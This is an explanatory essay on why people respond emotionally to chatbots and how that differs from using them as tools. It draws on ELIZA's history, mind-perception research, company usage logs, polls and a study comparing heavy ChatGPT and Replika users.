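# Why people respond emotionally to AI systems, and how that differs from using them as plain tools

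## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a tool or as a mind?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Many people use them as tools to finish tasks such as homework, code or a letter, and seek no relationship with the program. Others turn to them for emotional support, personal advice or company (affective use), and some grow attached to the program or come to believe that it has a mind. Computer scientists were already describing emotional responses to computers in the 1960s, in people who typed to a program far simpler than today's chatbots.

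The way people use a chatbot doesn't show whether they believe it is a tool or a mind. Suppose a student pastes in a draft essay, asks for a tighter conclusion, copies the result and closes the window. Her neighbour tells the same chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, reads the reply twice and writes back that nobody else has listened. He may believe the program has no awareness and still feel better for having written to it. The student may suspect that it is conscious, even though she only asked it for help with her essay.

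Treating an AI system as a mind can mean at least four things, each of which can occur without the others: behaving socially towards it, having feelings towards it, believing that it has a mind, and believing that the technology will change the world.

Social behaviour is the easiest to observe. People greet a chatbot, thank it and apologise for typing mistakes. They can do all of this from habit, without feeling anything or believing that the chatbot has a mind. Laboratory experiments have found that people are similarly polite to plain desktop computers.

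People can feel affection, gratitude or grief towards a system without believing it has a mind. In the 2005 edition of *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle quotes a woman who said of her electronic organiser, "When my Palm crashed, it was like a death." The woman explained that she had her life on it.

Psychologists use the term "mind ascription" for judging that something has mental capacities. This judgment can involve little emotion. For example, a philosopher may conclude on theoretical grounds that a chatbot has beliefs and still use it as a tool for formatting references.

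An investor can believe that AI is transformative, meaning that it will cause large and lasting change in work, science or social life, and still find every chatbot tiresome. Strong emotion may accompany that belief, but it is about the technology rather than a particular program. A translator may dread losing her livelihood to AI, for example, and feel nothing towards the program that threatens it. Conversely, someone may be fond of a chatbot and think the talk of an AI revolution is overblown.

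### ELIZA and the secretary

In the best-known case of people responding emotionally to a program, observers have conflated these things. In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that let a person type ordinary English to a computer and read typed replies. He presented it as a way to study communication between people and machines. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never meant to build a chatbot, and that the program's sudden fame obscured his purpose.

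ELIZA kept everything specific to a subject of conversation in a separate file, the script, which listed keywords and rules for taking a sentence apart and assembling a reply. The famous script, DOCTOR, replied like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely turns the patient's own words back into questions. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried by then had about fifty words.

Suppose the user types "You are very helpful." The program scans the sentence from left to right, looking up each word in its list and swapping first and second person, which leaves "I are very helpful". It finds one keyword, "you". The script's first pattern for that keyword is "I remind you of", with any words allowed before and after, and the sentence doesn't fit. The next pattern, "I are" with the same allowance, does fit, so the program splits the sentence into four parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very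 helpful". The pattern has a list of reply templates. The program takes the first, "What makes you think I am", adds the fourth part and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". It then records its place in the list so that it uses the next template the next time the pattern fits.

That next template begins "Does it please you to believe I am". In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user remarks that the program is not very aggressive and gets the first template back. Two remarks later she types that the program is afraid of her, and gets a reply asking whether it pleases her to believe so. A reader may well take this question for a therapist's probing, but the program produced it by moving to the second template in a list.

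The program produced the last line of the conversation with a cleverer trick. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program also stored a reworked copy of that sentence for later. The user's last remark, "Bullies", contained no keyword, so the program printed a stored question about whether this was connected with her boyfriend having made her come there. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that, except for this last line, any continuity readers had noticed in the dialogue was an illusion.

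Casting the program as a psychotherapist let it converse without any knowledge of the world, because users supplied that knowledge themselves. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose rather than concluding that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that the insight and background knowledge users found in the replies were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

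Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program over a long period, and one day she asked to try it. He wrote in 1967 that she knew she was talking to a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" At the time, he offered the story as a sign of how well the program kept up its illusion, but in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he told it as a warning. In that later passage, quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), he reports being startled at how deeply people became involved with DOCTOR and concludes that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

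The anecdote doesn't justify calling the secretary "delusional". She may have asked her employer to leave only because she didn't want him to read what she typed about her private life. Her request shows social behaviour and probably some feeling, but the only evidence about her beliefs is Weizenbaum's own statement that she knew what the program was. His daughter, Miriam Weizenbaum, has objected that his telling emphasises the secretary's supposed foolishness and misses her need for somewhere to express her feelings.

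Other evidence about ELIZA also needs careful reading. Before a first session, Weizenbaum's subjects were told to imagine a problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role, so they confided in the program partly because they were following instructions. The Eliza Archaeology project found a March 1965 version of the famous transcript with different wording and no mention of the user's mother, and its researchers think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. Later writers have also tended to treat the secretary and the "young lady" of the transcript as the same person, although nobody has established who the young lady was. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper offers somewhat better evidence that people mistook ELIZA for a human. In it he reports that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that it was not human, though he does not say how many.

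Weizenbaum had opened that paper with the maxim that to explain is to explain away, meaning that a program stops seeming magical once people see how it works. The secretary is weak evidence against this, since watching him write the program would not necessarily have taught her its rules. Turkle's report is stronger evidence, because many of his students and colleagues understood the program's limits but still confided in it and wanted to be alone with it. Explanation may have removed the belief, but the behaviour and the feeling remained.

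Weizenbaum worried about more than attachment. A University of St Andrews lecture outline, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists proposed automated therapy, and people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Only the wish for privacy is an emotional response to the system. The therapists saw ELIZA as an instrument with potentially far-reaching uses, and those who thought it had solved language understanding overrated the technology, which people can do without ever using it. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, Weizenbaum feared that people who attributed thoughts and feelings to computers would come to put the machines' decisions above human intuition and needs.

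### The ELIZA effect and the programs of today

The term "ELIZA effect", which came later, refers to reading more understanding or feeling into a program than its workings justify. The Eliza Archaeology project collects two well-known but subtly different definitions. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the effect as a susceptibility to read unwarranted understanding into strings of symbols, which sounds like a mistaken belief. In 1997, Turkle described it as a tendency to *treat* responsive programs as more intelligent than they are, which people can do knowingly. The secretary's behavior plausibly fits Turkle's definition, but it is doubtful that it fits Hofstadter's.

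Both definitions also assume that someone can say what a program's workings justify believing about it. This was simple for ELIZA, because anyone could read the script. Current chatbots, however, run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on a large amount of text by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. To write a reply, the program computes probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training steers the output towards the answers of a helpful assistant. Nobody wrote a rule for "You are very helpful", so no one can settle what the system understands by reading a list of rules.

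The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this difference is important. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports their view that the impression of dealing with an agent fades quickly with ELIZA but survives continued conversation with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over long exchanges, and that even unbroken consistency would not show the impression to be correct, since a better performance might just produce a stronger ELIZA effect. This seems right, though it does not show that the impression is wrong. Following an argument over fifty messages is some evidence that an LLM can keep track of arguments, but much weaker evidence that it feels anything. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether such systems are conscious, and the distinctions drawn here do not depend on the answer.

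### What people ascribe when they ascribe a mind

People make a similar distinction between keeping track and feeling when they think about minds. In 2007 the Harvard psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published an online survey about thirteen characters. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) lists seven living humans, from a fetus to the respondent, along with a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people took part. Each compared pairs of characters on one of eighteen mental capacities, such as which was more able to feel pain.

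The researchers then found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. They named the first group experience, and it had eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They named the second agency, and it had seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8. But agency is still needed to describe some of the characters, since respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience, and a baby the reverse.

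These dimensions describe what people attribute to robots and animals, and the survey cannot show what any of them actually has. They still help interpret what chatbot users say. Emotion recognition falls under agency, so a man who says that his chatbot can tell when he is upset has ascribed agency to it, and he can consistently add that it feels nothing. If he says that it worries about him, he has ascribed experience. Freire and colleagues stress the ethical point that someone can grant a system competence without granting that it has a welfare anyone could harm.

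The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, that people use to predict what a thing will do. People taking the physical stance predict from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as when they expect a dropped phone to fall. People taking the design stance ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as its makers intended, as when they expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. People taking the intentional stance treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could beat one by calculating its voltages, and few opponents know its code, but a player can predict its moves rather well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen.

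Experts attribute beliefs and wants to machines as readily as anyone. Turkle heard MIT programmers who were debugging a chess program explain its fault by saying that when it felt threatened, it wanted to advance its king. The student with the essay does the same when she remarks that the chatbot "thinks" she is writing for a history class and rewords her request. Such talk is therefore poor evidence of affective use, or of any settled view about minds.

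Dennett and his critics disagree about what the success of the intentional stance proves. Dennett held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail. Critics answer that a useful description can be false, and that a thermostat does not believe the room is cold even if it helps to say so. Freire and colleagues say that LLMs may support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals or memory, but that any stronger claim has to be argued separately for each capacity. The stance bears mainly on what the Harvard survey calls agency, because someone can predict a chatbot's next sentence from its apparent goals without learning anything about whether it feels pain.

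### Turkle's computer users

Turkle arrived at MIT in the 1970s and spent six years interviewing and watching people who used computers, including children, hobbyists, programmers and office workers. Most discussion at the time was about what she called the instrumental computer, the work the machine does. Turkle studied the "subjective computer", the machine's part in people's emotional lives and in how they think about themselves. She compared the computer to a Rorschach inkblot because different people saw different things in it.

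Home-computer hobbyists told Turkle that the machine does only what you tell it to do, and they enjoyed understanding it down to the simplest level. Many artificial-intelligence researchers instead valued programs that did more than anyone had specified. An account executive said that playing pinball was playing with a material, while playing the video game Asteroids was "like playing with a mind". Laura, aged six, decided that some talking and game-playing toys had minds but were not alive. She was calm when she decided this, and one of the toys had not yet begun beating her at noughts and crosses. Lucy, who was five and badly needed a friend, made one of these toys her constant companion and called it "a little alive", and Turkle thought that Lucy wanted it to be alive.

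Adults were divided in a similar way over ELIZA. Some tried to make the program talk nonsense to show that it was just a machine. Many more avoided questions that would have made it talk nonsense, and were disappointed once they figured out how it worked. They helped maintain an illusion they could see through, so it is hard to describe them as either believing or disbelieving it.

One person could also hold both attitudes. Turkle (1980), in *Computer as Rorschach*, describes an airline ticket agent who first called the computer neutral, passive and wholly under its operators' control, but by the end of the conversation was calling it a presence, almost a person. At work the agent blamed it when the airline could not honour a booking. Turkle argues that the computer seemed autonomous enough to blame but was not a colleague to whom the agent owed loyalty. The agent thus treated it as having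 agency but not experience, and showed it no affection. Turkle denies that such talk must reflect ignorance or a naive belief in intelligent machines. She attributes it to the nature of computation, which people can never fully define in more familiar terms.

Her evidence comes from interviews and observation. She chose settings in which people could use the computer expressively, and she acknowledged that this made the variety more dramatic. The evidence shows that the same machine drew very different responses, sometimes from the same person, but not how common each response was.

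## How many people use chatbots for tasks, and how many for feelings?

Researchers can now count the kinds of response that Turkle could only describe. Companies that run chatbots can sort the conversations on their servers, and pollsters can ask people what they use chatbots for. In the companies' data, 2 or 3 per cent of use concerns feelings, relationships or companionship, while in some surveys a quarter or a third of people say they use chatbots for such things. Most of the gap arises because the companies count messages or conversations and the pollsters count people, though some of it comes from broad definitions.

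### What people type to ChatGPT and Claude

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations that adults had with ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025, and took one message from each. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but none of them read the messages. Software removed personal details, and then an LLM classified each message into one of 24 categories, using the ten messages before it as context. The researchers checked the LLM's classifications against human judgments on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

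Most of the messages were about tasks. By the middle of 2025, practical guidance such as how-to advice made up about 29 per cent of messages, writing about 24 per cent, and looking up information also about 24 per cent. In two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Over the whole period, requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2 per cent of messages and computer programming 4.2 per cent. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent, and games and role-play 0.4 per cent.

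People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If 1.9 per cent of those were about relationships or personal reflection, that was still roughly 50 million a day. Requests for tutoring would have come to more than 260 million a day.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the messages by what the user wanted. They classed 49 per cent as asking for information or advice, 40 per cent as asking ChatGPT to do something, and 11 per cent as "expressing". This last category covers any message that asks for neither information nor a task, such as "Thanks, that worked", so its share should not be read as the share of emotional messages. "Expressing" also accounts for 9 per cent of work-related messages, which would be unlikely if it consisted mainly of personal disclosures.

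The 1.9 per cent figure probably understates affective use, though it's hard to say by how much. Each message could go into only one category, so the LLM may well classify a request for help wording a letter to an estranged brother as personal writing, and it could put a widower's question about sleeplessness under health and self-care. The sample also left out users who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. People may be more likely to delete conversations about personal matters, such as their marriage, than about practical ones.

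*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, covers about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It used a broader definition, counting a conversation as affective if an emotional or psychological need had prompted a personal exchange with Claude, including for interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual role-play. Even so, only 2.9 per cent of conversations were affective. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 per cent. Anthropic attributes the last figure to training Claude to discourage such role-play.

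The researchers excluded conversations in which people were producing content, such as blog posts or stories, because they considered this using Claude as a tool. To test whether their categories missed much of what remained, they had an LLM judge separately whether each of about 116,000 conversations mattered emotionally to the user, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025). The affective categories covered 86 per cent of those that did. The rest often involved medical information, the meaning of a dream or the analysis of a poem. A frightened person looking up a diagnosis would therefore not count as an affective user, but including every such conversation would raise the 2.9 per cent only slightly.

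The categories overlap considerably. Most conversations in every category except sexual role-play also counted as interpersonal advice. Anthropic also noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, even though the person had come for something else.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people were seeking personal guidance in about 6 per cent of a sample of conversations from March and April 2026. This is twice the earlier figure of 2.9 per cent, but the difference isn't evidence of rapid growth because the two studies counted different things. The 2026 study counted people who asked what they should do in their own lives, whether or not emotion came into it. It would include someone asking whether to pay off a credit card before saving for a house, whom the 2025 study would have left out, but not someone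 who only wanted company, whom the 2025 study would have counted. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of the guidance conversations, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent (about 0.7 per cent of the whole sample) and personal finance 11 per cent.

There is better evidence that people increasingly use ChatGPT outside work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later, mostly because existing users changed their habits. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), later OpenAI data showed the work share still falling up to December 2025. But this is weak evidence of growing affective use, because requests for recipes and holiday plans also count as unrelated to work. The data also cover only individual accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which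 extends the series to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Some of the work missing from the consumer figures may have moved to company accounts or Codex.

A 2025 ranking by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders reached a very different conclusion, that therapy and companionship are the most common use of generative AI. He collected and labelled posts from Reddit, Quora and other websites. Chatterji and colleagues think this method probably gave an unrepresentative picture, and they are surely right, because people have more reason to write online about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened a cover letter.

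The company logs have the opposite weakness because they cover only general-purpose assistants, ChatGPT and Claude. Neither study includes companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies sell as friends or partners. Anthropic says that platforms built for companionship or role-play may show very different patterns.

### What people tell pollsters

In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed American internet users for Elon University in North Carolina. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27 per cent of adult internet users are "AI companion users". YouGov screened 4,031 adults and then questioned at length the 1,000 who qualified, according to the full results from the poll's directors (Rainie and Husser, 2026).

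To qualify, people had to use an LLM at least occasionally and to have used AI in the past six months for at least one of the seven purposes listed in the table. The second column gives the share of the 1,000 who chose each purpose. The third multiplies that share by 27 per cent to estimate how common each use is among all American adults online.

| Purpose | Share of the 1,000 who qualified | Rough share of all online adults |
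|---|---|---|
| Amusing or entertaining themselves | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on their mind | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

"Companion user" is a misleading name for this group, which includes people who ask ChatGPT for limericks and people who rehearse job interviews with a chatbot. Amusement is by far the most common of the seven purposes, and the published figures don't show how many people qualified through amusement alone. But everyone who asked for personal advice would have qualified anyway, and they make up about 10 per cent of online adults. The share who used a chatbot for at least one of the six purposes other than amusement is therefore between about 10 and 27 per cent.

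The share of these users who call their chatbot a friend also depends on how the pollsters asked. In answer to one question, 31 per cent said they considered it a friend, 53 per cent said it was not a friend, and 15 per cent said it was more complicated. Much earlier in the questionnaire, the same people had chosen one of three statements to describe their relationship with AI: 45 per cent chose "just a tool I use like a search engine or calculator", 38 per cent said it was mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and only 17 per cent said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante.

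One reason for the difference may be that the earlier question offered a comfortable middle answer. The order of the questions may also have mattered. The friendship question was number 66, after respondents had said whether AI understood them, comforted them, cared about their well-being and would leave a gap if it vanished. Answering fifty such questions could make people more willing to use the word "friend". Neither figure is obviously correct, and it would be unwise to quote the 31 per cent without the 17.

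Other questions asked more directly about feelings towards the system. Of the 1,000, 36 per cent agreed that they felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24 per cent would miss it a lot and 36 per cent would not miss it at all. As shares of all online adults, the measures of attachment range from about 5 per cent (somewhat like a friend or confidante) to about 10 per cent (emotionally connected). That range is probably the best available estimate of how many American adults have grown attached to a chatbot, though it leaves out people who have become fond of one they use only for work, because the pollsters did not ask them these questions.

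Many of the 1,000 respondents insisted that AI was a tool, and one called the idea of anything personal with it "abhorrent". Another described a very serious affective use, venting suicidal feelings to AI without fear of judgment, but added, "I don't feel a relationship with it."

Age made more difference than sex. More than a third of adults under 50 met the poll's definition, compared with 17 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 14 per cent of those 65 and over. Among men, 30 per cent met it, compared with 24 per cent of women.

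Surveys of younger people generally give even higher numbers. For a study published in November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Gault also describes that third as having "an AI companion", which suggests lasting use, but the question would also count someone who had used a chatbot for company only once.

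In most countries, those who had used AI as a companion were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or low one, though almost half of the Australians rated it highly, compared with only 12 per cent of the Poles. About 20 per cent of the young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily for any purpose, compared with almost 40 per cent in Brazil.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, asked 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, which it defined as emotive tools that take on a persona, as distinct from assistants like ChatGPT. Futurism reports that about three in four had tried one. Although these bots are sold for company, about 46 per cent said they had mainly used them as tools. About 33 per cent said they used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that covered conversation practice and role-playing as well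 as friendship and romance.

The Pew Research Center's February 2026 report *How Teens Use and View AI* gives a much lower figure because Pew asked a narrower question. Just over half of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and only about one in eight had used them for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media would count a teenager who only role-plays with a chatbot as a social user, but that teenager would have no reason to answer yes to Pew's question.

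### Counting messages and counting people

Even with identical definitions, a study of messages and a survey of people can give very different percentages. Imagine 100 users who each send a chatbot 100 messages. Seventy write only about tasks. The other 30 each send 7 personal messages and 93 about tasks such as recipes, code and homework, so 210 of the 10,000 messages are personal. A company that sorted the messages would correctly find that about 2 per cent were personal, and a pollster who asked the users would correctly find that 30 per cent had used the chatbot for personal matters.

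When everyone sends the same number of messages, the rule is a simple multiplication:

share of messages that are personal = share of people who send any × the personal share of those people's messages

Here that is 30 per cent times 7 per cent, or 2.1 per cent. The two percentages would match only if the people who confided in the chatbot used it for nothing else.

The personal share of messages can also change while people confide just as much as before. Suppose the same 30 people find the chatbot so useful for work that they now send 200 messages each, of which 7 are still personal. The total rises to 13,000 and the personal share falls to 1.6 per cent. A falling share in a company's data would therefore be poor evidence that people were losing interest in chatbots as confidants.

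The results also depend on the length of time each study covers. Elon's pollsters asked about the past six months, and a single evening was enough to qualify. Chatterji and colleagues looked at one message from each conversation. Anthropic's 2026 study falls in between, because its researchers filtered a million conversations for unique users and kept about 639,000. This keeps people who talk to Claude all day from dominating the result, but it includes only one conversation per person. Someone who asked about a rash that day may have asked about a break-up the week before.

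OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried and were sending 50 per cent more messages a day. Somebody who signs up to get through a statistics course has many chances over the following months to type something personal. The share of people who have ever done so can therefore grow steadily while the share of messages that are personal hardly changes.

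If personal messages were spread at random across users, with each message having a 2 per cent chance of being personal, someone who sent 100 messages would have an 87 per cent chance of sending at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Nearly every regular user would then be an emotional user. Far fewer people report such use in the surveys, which suggests that some people account for much more of it than others.

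The arithmetic shows that the low figures from the logs and the high figures from the surveys are compatible, but it can't convert one into the other. The ChatGPT study covers adult users around the world, while Elon's 27 per cent is a share of Americans online, including those who never use a chatbot. Surveys also depend on memory and candour, and people may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they talk to a machine when they are lonely. Messages to chatbots are overwhelmingly about tasks, but a substantial minority of people use chatbots for emotional matters. Estimating how many people might be affected if a chatbot gives bad advice about a marriage requires the count of people, not messages.

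### Schoolwork

Homework is the usual example of using a chatbot as a plain tool, but it is hard to measure from chat logs. The ChatGPT study leaves out users who say they are under 18, so it misses most schoolchildren. Its category for tutoring and teaching also includes adults learning Spanish for a holiday. Some homework falls under other categories. A student who wants her essay tightened counts under writing, and one with an equation to solve may count under mathematical calculation. Homework use could therefore be higher or lower than the 10.2 per cent reported for tutoring.

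In Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, users under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he had expected young people to be heavier users but was surprised by the scale.

In late 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. Its *Recommendations for Industry* reports that learning was the dominant use of chatbots in all three countries. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily users described more personal and emotional use than others did, so a teenager who relies on a chatbot for schoolwork may well be using it for other things too.

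"Help with homework" can mean different requests. A student stuck on a chemistry problem can ask why an equation has to balance, or ask for the balanced equation and copy it. Chatterji and colleagues would class the first request as asking and the second as doing. Among university students, explanation seems more common than copying. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, polled about a thousand undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. They mostly used AI to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest research ideas, and just under a fifth had put AI-generated text directly into their assessed work.

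Most of the teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey said that chatbots helped them understand material more deeply, which is closer to how people describe a good tutor than a calculator. But students can learn from a chatbot without feeling any affection for it, just as they can from a textbook.

Using a chatbot for schoolwork can still stir up feelings. A substantial share of teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab's study, particularly in the United States, said they felt less creative when using AI. In the British poll, about half the students said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off using it. Saving time was among their main reasons for using it, which may bring relief when a deadline is close.

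These feelings are a third kind. A student who worries about an accusation is afraid of her university, one who feels guilty is judging his own conduct, and the teenagers who feel less creative are troubled about themselves. None of them need feel anything towards the chatbot or have a view about what AI will do to the world. The companies' data also doesn't show these feelings, because a student who is ashamed of asking for a finished essay can type exactly the same request as one who doesn't care.

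## Are tool users and emotional users different people?

Judging from the surveys and company logs, a minority of users seem to account for much of the emotional use. These people may differ from other users in personality or in what they believe about machines. Or they may be much like everyone else, except that they picked a chatbot designed for friendship or were lonely when they started.

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, compared 101 users of ChatGPT with 101 users of the companion chatbot Replika. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord. All were heavy users who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Fifteen people from each group also gave long interviews.

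### How heavy users rank the chatbot's roles

Participants ranked sixteen roles by how they treated their chatbot. The table gives the average rank for eight of the roles, where 16 is the highest.

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Teammate | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
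| Human | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

As the researchers had predicted, ChatGPT users mostly treated their chatbot as an assistant or tool, and Replika users mostly treated theirs as a friend. But "advisor" came third among ChatGPT users and second among Replika users, and the two groups ranked "teammate" about equally.

Users of Replika, a chatbot sold for companionship, ranked "partner" level with "assistant" on average, but they disagreed sharply about romance. Their ranks for "partner" varied more than they would have if all sixteen ranks had been equally common, so many users must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

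### Large gaps in feeling, small gaps in personality

The next table compares the groups' average scores for feelings, beliefs and personal traits. The scales differ from row to row, so to make the gaps comparable, the last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen Replika user scores higher than a randomly chosen ChatGPT user. The calculation uses the effect sizes that Manoli and colleagues report and assumes roughly bell-shaped scores. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

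| Measure | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Chance that the Replika user scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love for the chatbot | 2.44 | 6.61 | 82% |
| Affective trust | 4.03 | 5.74 | 80% |
| Perceived mind | 3.81 | 5.74 | 80% |
| Techno-animism | 2.60 | 3.68 | 70% |
| Anthropomorphism | 2.98 | 3.85 | 64% |
| Openness to experience | 5.11 | 5.60 | 62% |
| Depression | 3.09 | 4.30 | 60% |
| Neuroticism | 3.55 | 3.67 | 52% |
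| Cognitive trust | 4.49 | 4.56 | 51% |
| Extraversion | 3.37 | 3.36 | 50% |
| Education | 3.65 | 2.97 | 36% |
| Household income | 5.60 | 4.45 | 34% |

Replika users loved their chatbot far more than ChatGPT users loved theirs. The gaps were nearly as large in perceived mind and in affective trust, which includes being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot. Cognitive trust, which includes being willing to take its advice about school and work, was almost the same in both groups.

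ChatGPT users also had feelings towards the system, though mostly milder ones such as gratitude. They reported about as much gratitude towards ChatGPT (6.74) as Replika users reported love for Replika (6.61). Replika users reported more gratitude (7.80) than ChatGPT users did, but the two groups differed much less in gratitude than in love.

The differences in personal traits were smaller. The largest was in techno-animism, the belief that machines can have a soul or spirit, which was stronger among Replika users. They were also more inclined to anthropomorphise robots and other technology, more open to new experience and more depressed, while ChatGPT users had more education and higher incomes. The groups did not differ reliably on most of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists commonly measure. They scored nearly the same on extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism,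 and on how well they felt they related to technology.

If you took one user from each group and guessed that the one with the higher depression score uses Replika, you would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The groups therefore do differ in depression, but depression scores are a poor way to predict which individuals will grow attached to a chatbot.

Replika users were also lonelier, more anxious and less agreeable on average, but these differences were not statistically significant after Manoli and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The groups may still differ in these traits, because a study with about a hundred people in each group can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The gap in loneliness was 0.3, nearly as large as the gap in depression, which was significant.

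The researchers also measured these traits only after people had become heavy users. A woman who believes that artificial beings contain a spirit may have chosen Replika for that reason, or may have come to believe it after a year of talking to it. Depression, too, may have come before the heavy use or developed during it.

### Similar forecasts and a similar sense of threat

The two groups had more similar views about the future of AI than about their own chatbots. Manoli and colleagues asked about sentience, which they defined as the capacity for positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. They found that 58.4 per cent of ChatGPT users and 55.4 per cent of Replika users thought AI would become sentient, and the median forecast in both groups was ten years away.

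Replika and ChatGPT users disagreed more about whether AI was already sentient. Among Replika users, 27.7 per cent believed it was, compared with 8.9 per cent of ChatGPT users. About a third of ChatGPT users thought AI would never be sentient, twice the share among Replika users. Still, more than 70 per cent of Replika users did not think any existing AI was sentient, although as a group they reported a great deal of love for one.

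Both groups also felt similarly threatened by AI. ChatGPT users averaged 4.41 on this measure and Replika users 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT users scored significantly higher on caution towards AI and fear of the chatbot, although fear was low in both groups. In this sample, the tool users were, if anything, a little more worried about the technology.

### Bounded personhood

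Many of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to a chatbot but either denied that it was really a person or could not bring themselves to say it was. The researchers call this "bounded personhood".

A 52-year-old man who tried Replika when he was lonely after separating from his wife described himself as married to it. He took it for walks in the park on his phone, and they were expecting a virtual child. He also called this world make-believe and said he was "not ready" to believe that Replika truly had thoughts and emotions. A 23-year-old ChatGPT user doubted that the program was alive but said that deleting the app would feel like killing it.

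Some interviewees held back because they were not ready to grant human status to something that wasn't human. Others feared becoming dependent, or saw the relationship as one-sided because it served only them. Manoli and colleagues suggest that shame matters too, since a man who expects his family to think he is crazy has a reason to say the AI is only a program. They also think the boundary may be useful because it lets people keep control without owing anything.

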